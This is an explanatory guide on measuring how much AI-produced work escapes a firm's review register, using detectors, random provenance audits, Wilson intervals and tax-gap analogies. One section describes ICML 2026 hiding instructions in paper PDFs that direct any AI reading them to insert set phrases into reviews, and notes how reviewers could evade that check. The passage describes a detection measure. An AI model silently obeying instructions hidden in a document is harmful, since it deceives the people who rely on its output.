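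Even a large gap between detected and disclosed AI use can be mostly detector error. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses a study that reported AI use in 90% of articles and disclosure in 1%. It suggests that false positives and unclear rules may account for part of the gap. Without the detector's results for older articles, nobody can tell how large that part is.

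### Hidden instructions at a conference

The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used a more certain test on reviewers who had agreed to a rule banning AI (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any AI model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

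They found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers bound by the ban. That is about 1% of all the conference's reviews, but the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had promised not to was higher. Only 51 of the 506 had AI-written text in more than half of their reviews. The other 455 either used AI for only some of their reviews or left traces of it in only some.

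The figure is a minimum because reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the text or removing the hidden instruction, which was public knowledge for most of the review period. Most AI models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but the organisers thought they might have caught only the most careless users.

The method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews. At ICML that chance was 0.0001, and a person also checked each case.

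Reviewing a paper is fairly similar to writing a report from a brief, although reviewers are usually volunteers. A firm could hide instructions in the documents it sends to freelancers, but this would catch only those who gave the whole file to an AI tool and copied the answer. The firm might also lose the freelancers' trust. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports criticism of a similar check at another conference, NeurIPS.

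### Auditing a random sample

In a provenance audit, a firm investigates how people made a random sample of finished items. Unlike the indirect questions in a list experiment, the audit asks a named person about a particular piece of work. In the running example it could work like this:

1. The firm lists the 9,000 unregistered items from its delivery records and uses random numbers to choose 300.
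2. It promises in writing that nobody will face a penalty for anything the audit finds about AI use.
3. An interviewer from outside the maker's department opens the item with the maker and asks which parts came from an AI tool.
4. The interviewer looks at drafts and the file's version history.
5. The interviewer applies the threshold of one half and records the item as AI-produced, not AI-produced or unresolved.

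Karr and colleagues recommend similar evidence for academic work, including drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation. None of it is conclusive. If four finished pages appear in the version history at once, the author may have pasted them from a chatbot or from last year's report. Even if the text grew line by line, the author may have retyped a chatbot's answer.

Suppose the audit finds 20 AI-produced items among the 300. That is 6.7%, which gives 600 hidden items among the 9,000. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is:

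[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

p is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 4.4% to 10.1%, or about 390 to 910 hidden items. On the strict count, coverage would be between 47% and 65%. Doubling the sample to 600 items would narrow the range to about 440 to 810 hidden items if the share stayed the same.

The interval is slightly too narrow if the sample includes several items by the same person. It is valid only if the firm chose the items at random. If managers swap out awkward items or choose ones that look suspicious, the result no longer applies to the other 8,700 items.

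Unresolved items can matter more than sampling error. If the makers of 30 of the 300 items have left the firm and their drafts are gone, the number of AI-produced items in the sample could be anywhere from 20 to 50. The estimate would then range from 600 to 1,500 before allowing for sampling error.

A detector can make the audit more efficient. Suppose the detector from the first example has flagged 648 of the 9,000 items. Hidden items are far more common among those 648 than among the rest, so the firm could audit 100 flagged and 200 unflagged items, estimate the number of hidden items in each group and add the two. This would reduce the margin of error from about ±250 items to about ±150. The interviewer shouldn't know which items the detector flagged, because knowing could influence how they judge doubtful cases.

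### How false denials lower the estimate

Some people will claim they wrote an item that AI produced. The ICML reviewers had agreed not to use AI, and hundreds used it anyway, so a firm shouldn't expect everyone to be honest when it asks. If the drafts don't show that AI produced the item, the audit counts it as human work.

Let d be the share of hidden items in the sample that the audit misses in this way. As with under-reporting in a survey, the firm divides the original estimate by the share that came to light, 1 − d:

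| Share of hidden items missed (d) | Estimated hidden items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 390 to 910 |
| 25% | 800 | 520 to 1,210 |
| 50% | 1,200 | 780 to 1,810 |

A larger sample only narrows the interval around an estimate that is too low. If the audit misses half the hidden items, a very large sample would still give an estimate of 600 when the true number is 1,200.

The firm can roughly estimate d by including items that it knows from the licensed assistant's logs are AI-produced, without telling the interviewer. If the audit classes 10 of 40 such items as human work, d is about 25%. The rate is probably higher for items made with banned tools, because their makers have more to lose and leave fewer records.

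The audit can also mistake human work for AI work. For example, an analyst may say that AI "wrote" a summary when it supplied only a third of the substance. If the audit wrongly counted 1% of human items as AI-produced and missed no hidden ones, the correction formula would reduce the estimate from 600 to about 515. Looking at the drafts helps prevent this error, which is one reason not to rely on the interview alone.

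### Why the results should not be used against individuals

When hidden items are rare, most of even an accurate detector's flags can be wrong. If 90 of the 9,000 items were hidden, the detector in the first example would flag 72 of them and 178 human items, so 71% of the flagged items would be human work.

The mistakes would also affect some people more than others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. False-positive rates differed widely between detectors, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. An employee could therefore be suspected of using AI because a colleague tidied up their report.

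People who wrote their own work may have no way to prove it. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote their paper. Russell and colleagues say their newspaper results are not accusations, even though their detector made very few mistakes on old articles.

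A correct flag doesn't prove misconduct either. The firm's rules may have exempted the item from disclosure, or the author may have used AI only to improve the wording. The mixture method can't support an accusation because it doesn't classify individual documents.

The audit gives much better evidence about individual items, but the firm gets that evidence by promising not to punish anyone. If it disciplines even one of the 20 people who admitted using AI, staff will have good reason to deny using it next time. The firm should decide in advance what it will do if an audit uncovers a serious error in delivered work. It can correct the work and tell the client without penalising the person who was honest about how they made it.

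ICML did punish individuals, rejecting 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. But its test was designed for judging individual cases, and the reviewers had agreed to the rule beforehand. A firm that wants to enforce an AI ban needs a separate procedure with a similar standard of proof.

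## Reporting coverage when some AI work stays hidden

A firm that has surveyed its staff, searched its logs and audited finished work will probably have conflicting estimates of how many items are hidden. It can still publish an honest figure by giving reported coverage with a range that allows for the hidden items.

### From several estimates to one range

Suppose the firm in the running example has three estimates for the same quarter:

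| Hidden items | How the firm got the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | It searched the licensed assistant's log for a random 450 of the 9,000 unregistered items and found that 20 were AI-produced | Leaves out everything made with other tools |
| 600 | Its provenance audit found 20 AI-produced items among a random 300 | Leaves out items whose makers denied using AI |
| 1,100 | In a survey, 11 of 200 staff said their last item was AI-produced and undeclared, and the firm doubled the result to allow for false answers | The doubling is a guess |

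The firm can get from these estimates to a published figure in six steps:

1. Fix the work item, the threshold and the period before anyone sees a result. Here an item is one entry in the delivery records, the threshold is one half and the period is a quarter.
2. State what the register contains, which is 1,000 AI-produced items, 900 of them reviewed, out of 10,000 delivered.
3. List every estimate of hidden items with its main weakness, including any estimate that managers dislike.
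4. Choose a low and a high number of hidden items, and write down the reasons.
5. Put both numbers into the coverage formula.
6. Publish reported coverage beside the adjusted range.

Step 5 gives these results:

| Hidden items | True coverage if nobody checked them | If colleagues checked half |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64% | 79% |
| 600 | 56% | 75% |
| 1,100 | 43% | 69% |

The published statement could then be:

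> Reviewers checked 900 of the 1,000 items that the firm knows to be AI-produced (90%). The firm estimates that another 400 to 1,100 AI-produced items are missing from its register. If nobody checked those, coverage was between 43% and 64%.

A firm that has evidence about incidental review can add the right-hand column, as long as it explains where the one half came from.

The low end of the range should be a number the firm has direct evidence for. The log search provides one, though the true number is probably higher because the search covers only one tool. The high end should be the largest estimate whose assumptions the firm can't rule out. The estimate of 1,100 assumes that half of the staff concerned answered falsely. Nobody at the firm knows whether they did, but it is plausible, so the range should include 1,100.

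The firm should state that a range chosen this way is not a 95% interval. Sampling error alone would allow 260 to 610 hidden items for the log search, 390 to 910 for the audit and 470 to 1,730 for the survey. If 1,730 items were hidden, coverage would be 33%.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also estimated a hidden quantity as a range. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud. GAO separately simulated recorded fraud cases, possible fraud within unpaid tax and the shadow economy, then combined the results. The high end is 2.6 times the low end, about the same ratio as 1,100 to 400, and GAO still considers the range useful for deciding how much to spend on controls.

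### Correcting an audit for what it misses

Tax authorities have long had to estimate income that people do not declare. The US tax agency, the IRS, audits a random sample of tax returns and then adds an allowance for what its examiners missed. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), this allowance raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, so nearly half of the final figure is an estimate of what the audits missed. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, also multiplies its audit results to allow for missed tax (*Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps*, 2020).

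The IRS bases its allowance on differences between examiners. It estimates what the best examiner would have found in every audit and raises the other results to that level. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the final figure is too high or too low. The figure is too low if every examiner misses the same kind of income, and it may be too high if some examiners report under-declared income that doesn't exist.

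A firm could try this with its provenance audit. Suppose three interviewers each audited 100 randomly assigned items and found 4, 6 and 10 that were AI-produced. If the third interviewer was better at getting honest answers, the rate among all unregistered items is 10%, which means 900 hidden items instead of 600. But differences that small could easily be chance, because the third interviewer's sample may have contained more AI-produced items. The IRS generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income, and few firms will run enough interviews for a comparable test. Mixing in items the firm already knows are AI-produced is a more practical way to measure what an audit misses.

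### Why the estimates should not be averaged

The average of 400, 600 and 1,100 has no clear meaning. It is 700, which would put coverage at 53%, but the log search measures hidden work from only one tool and so pulls the average down. If the firm searched a second log and found 100 items, the average would fall to 550, although the firm would have learned of more hidden work.

Similarly, in Wolfrath and colleagues' study of medical articles, the articles that disclosed AI use overlapped little with those the detector flagged, so an average of the two shares would describe neither group.

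Adding the three estimates would also be wrong, because many items from the licensed assistant would appear in both the log search and the audit. Estimates can be added when each covers a separate part of the work. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024) adds four components to get its figure for income tax and related taxes, such as self-employed people's returns and employers' payroll taxes, each estimated with suitable methods. A firm could likewise estimate hidden code changes from tool records and hidden reports from an audit, and add the two.

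When estimates of the same quantity disagree, the firm should find out why. The audit's estimate of 600 hidden items and the survey's estimate of 1,100 would agree if makers had successfully denied AI use for 45% of the hidden items in the audit. If a test with known AI-produced items shows that the audit misses only 25%, the corrected estimate is 800 hidden items, which puts coverage at 50%. The survey also gives 800 if staff admitted 69% of their undeclared items instead of half.

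Financial auditors have a similar rule. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, requires auditors to do further work when two sources of evidence conflict. Under the same standard, collecting more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality.

A firm can reasonably pool two estimates that differ only by chance. If a second random audit of the same quarter found 26 AI-produced items among another 300, the firm could combine the samples to get 46 out of 600, which gives an estimate of 690 hidden items.

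### When the range is too wide to use

Whether a range is too wide depends on how the firm will use it. Suppose the firm counts hidden items as unreviewed and has decided to hire more reviewers if coverage is below 80%. The whole range from 43% to 64% is below that level, so the firm can hire now without paying for a better estimate.

If the firm would hire only when coverage is below 60%, the range isn't enough to decide whether to hire. Coverage is 60% when there are 500 hidden items, so the decision depends on whether there are more or fewer than that. Auditing 300 or even 600 items wouldn't be enough to find out, because 500 lies within both intervals. The firm would have to audit well over 1,000 items to be reasonably sure, and it would probably do better to spend that time reviewing work.

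Auditors set the acceptable level of error before they test. In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor can tolerate errors of $50,000 in an account of $1 million. If the estimate from the sample is $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true amount is below the limit. If the estimate is just under $50,000, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true amount exceeding the limit is too high. A firm that sets its minimum coverage at 60% should be equally cautious about an estimate of 61%.

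Counting incidental review can make the range much wider. If the firm wants to count it but doesn't know how common it is, coverage could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, a range too wide to support almost any decision. With 600 hidden items, coverage can vary by 37.5 percentage points depending on how many of them colleagues checked. If nobody checked any hidden items, increasing their number from 400 to 1,100 lowers coverage by 21 points. The firm would therefore learn more by asking the recipients of a sample of items whether they checked them than by refining its count of hidden items.

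### Sampling all work for review

The main alternative is to draw items for review from everything the firm delivers, whether or not AI produced it. The denominator is then 10,000, which the firm can get from its delivery records. Staff can't avoid review by leaving the AI box blank, and no one has to decide whether AI supplied 45% or 55% of a report.

Auditors use the same principle to find missing entries. AS 2315 points out that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor might start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, also advises starting from the underlying documents and working towards the ledger. The firm's delivery records correspond to the shipping documents, and its AI register corresponds to the ledger.

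The cost is that most reviews would go to work that people wrote. If there are 600 hidden items, a random 900 of the 10,000 would contain on average:

| Type of item | Reviews now | Reviews in a random sample of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Registered AI-produced items | 900 | 90 |
| Hidden AI-produced items | 0 | 54 |
| Human work | 0 | 756 |

If reviewers checked a random sample of 900 of the firm's 10,000 items, they would reach 54 hidden items that they now miss, but they would check only 144 of the 1,600 AI-produced items, or 9%. To check 90% of AI-produced items without knowing which they are, the firm would need about 9,000 reviews, ten times as many as now. A sample of 900 is enough to estimate how often the firm's work contains serious errors (to within about 1.4 percentage points if the rate is 5%), but reviewers can't correct errors in the 9,100 items they don't open.

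The firm would also lose checks designed for AI errors, such as looking up every source, unless reviewers applied them to everything. If the checks take an extra half hour per item, applying them to everything would add 450 hours, including 378 on human work. Some of that time would be useful, because people also misquote sources and get sums wrong. But the firm could no longer say whether people still check what AI produces, which was the reason for measuring coverage.

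Sampling all work is the better choice when AI produces most of it. If 8,000 of the 10,000 items were AI-produced, a random 900 would include about 720 of them, and a separate register would add little. Sampling all work also suits clients of freelancers, who see only the finished work, and firms whose staff would ignore a declaration form. It doesn't suit an organisation whose rules require it to review all AI outputs, such as Australia's Department of Finance, or one where AI work is rare and dangerous.

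Many firms could combine the two approaches. Under AS 2315, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and they may sample the rest in groups of similar items. The firm could review the 500 items that would do the most harm if they were wrong, whether people or AI made them, and a random 400 of the other 9,500. It should not apply the error rate from the 500 to the rest, because the 500 were not chosen at random.

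The interviewer could then ask the people who made the 400 items how they produced them, so the same sample would also serve as a provenance audit. People would have less reason to lie than on a declaration form, because the firm would already be reviewing the item.

### Getting more work into the register

A firm can reduce the number of hidden items as well as estimate it. Some evidence supports each of the usual measures except lighter review, but almost none of it comes from workplace tests.

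Approved tools seem to draw people away from personal accounts. Netskope, which sells security software, found that among AI users at its customers, the share using personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. In Europe, the share on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*.

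These figures count users, not work items, and they do not show that the managed accounts caused the fall. The number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year, so a firm that followed both trends would have gone from 78 people on personal accounts to 141. Approved tools attracted most of the new users, but the total amount of hidden work may still have grown.

People also keep using other tools after their employer provides one. In Netskope's data, the share of AI users who switch between personal and managed accounts rose from 4% to 9%, and from 7% to 15% in Europe. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools to hospitals, 23% of experienced health workers who had used unapproved tools said those tools worked better than the approved ones. Banning the alternatives is unlikely to solve this. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use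 at work, found that use differed little between types of employer policy, and it predicts that staff will get around bans by switching to other tools.

With automatic capture, the software makes the register entry, for example when someone exports a draft from the licensed assistant into a document. The best evidence that this might help comes from tax reporting. People misreport about 1% of income when employers or other third parties report most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. The comparison overstates the effect of reporting alone because employers also withhold tax from wages, as Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Self-employed people may also differ from employees in other ways. No one appears to have measured how automatic capture affects an AI register. Like other monitoring, it can't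 record work done on a personal phone and might push more work there.

The closest evidence on declarations without penalties comes from academic publishing. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR conference and 40% of those submitted to EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Neither conference strictly enforced its disclosure policy. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that the share was only about 0.1% among the journal papers He and Bu searched, even though roughly 70% of the journals they analysed had AI policies. The fields and search methods differed, so penalties may have nothing to do with the gap.

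The way an organisation asks about AI use probably also affects disclosure, as the higher disclosure rate at Elsevier in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* suggests. Many freelancers disclose AI use only if a client asks, so a compulsory question at submission is the cheapest measure to try first. The question should include a "no" option so that nobody can leave it blank.

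Declarations can be common but uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement in 95 unrelated ICLR papers. A firm can make copying less useful by asking which parts AI produced and what the author checked. *When disclosure rules are not enough* suggests that readers who learn only that someone used AI may judge the work harshly before they can see how the author verified it. Details might soften that reaction, although Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people disclosed that a human had reviewed the output.

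Lighter review for low-risk items should make declaring them less of a burden. Auditors similarly use sampling because of the cost of checking everything, but there is no evidence that lighter review makes staff more willing to declare AI use. Staff might describe risky items as low-risk, so someone who did not produce the items should check a sample of their risk labels.

If a firm reviews less of its low-risk work, it needs to report coverage separately for each level of risk. Suppose staff declared all 1,600 AI-produced items, and the firm reviewed all 600 high-risk ones and a random 200 of the 1,000 low-risk ones. Overall coverage would be only 50%, but coverage of the high-risk items would be 100%, and the firm would do 100 fewer reviews than it does now.

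### How better disclosure can look like a decline

Suppose these measures work and staff declare 300 of the 600 hidden items. Colleagues had already checked 60 of the 300 to the firm's required standard. The register now holds 1,300 items, of which people have reviewed 960, so reported coverage falls from 90% to 74%.

Reported coverage fell without anyone becoming less careful. If colleagues checked none of the 300 items that are still hidden, true coverage was 960 ÷ 1,600, or 60%, both before and after the declarations. The reported figure was 30 points too high before them and is 14 points too high now. The firm also has a list of 340 registered items that nobody has reviewed, up from 100, and can start checking them.

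Managers who see only the two percentages may blame the new declaration form for the fall in coverage. The firm can prevent this by publishing the size of the register and reporting coverage separately for old and new kinds of declarations. Coverage is still 90% for the kinds of work that staff already declared, and 20% for the newly declared items.

The firm can also restate earlier quarters. HMRC reviews its tax gap estimates every year and explains any revisions, up or down. In June 2026 it again amended its figures for previous years (HMRC, 2026). If the firm has good reason to think that staff left out similar items last quarter, it can publish a revised estimate of about 74% for that quarter beside the original 90%.

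A bonus or target tied to reported coverage would penalize the team that declared the 300 items. While the register is still growing, managers could instead set a deadline for reviewing newly declared items.

### A checklist for someone else's figure

Auditors who rely on a company's own data must test whether it is complete as well as accurate. Someone who receives a coverage figure from a supplier or another department can do much the same with eight questions:

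1. What counts as one work item, and how much of it must come from AI before it enters the register?
2. How many items are in the register, and how many did the organisation deliver in total? A percentage without these numbers is of little use.
3. Who decides whether an item enters the register, and does declaring it cause the maker delay or trouble?
4. Has anyone drawn a random sample of delivered items and checked whether the AI-produced ones were in the register? An audit of the register alone can't find omissions.
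5. Does the organisation give a range for hidden items and explain what each method leaves out? Zero needs as much evidence as any other number.
6. What did a reviewer have to do for an item to count as reviewed, and does the figure include checks by people who did not know that AI was involved?
7. Has the register grown or shrunk since the last figure, and did the rules for declaring change?
8. Would the decision be different at the low end of the range than at the high end? If so, the organisation needs better evidence before anyone relies on the figure.
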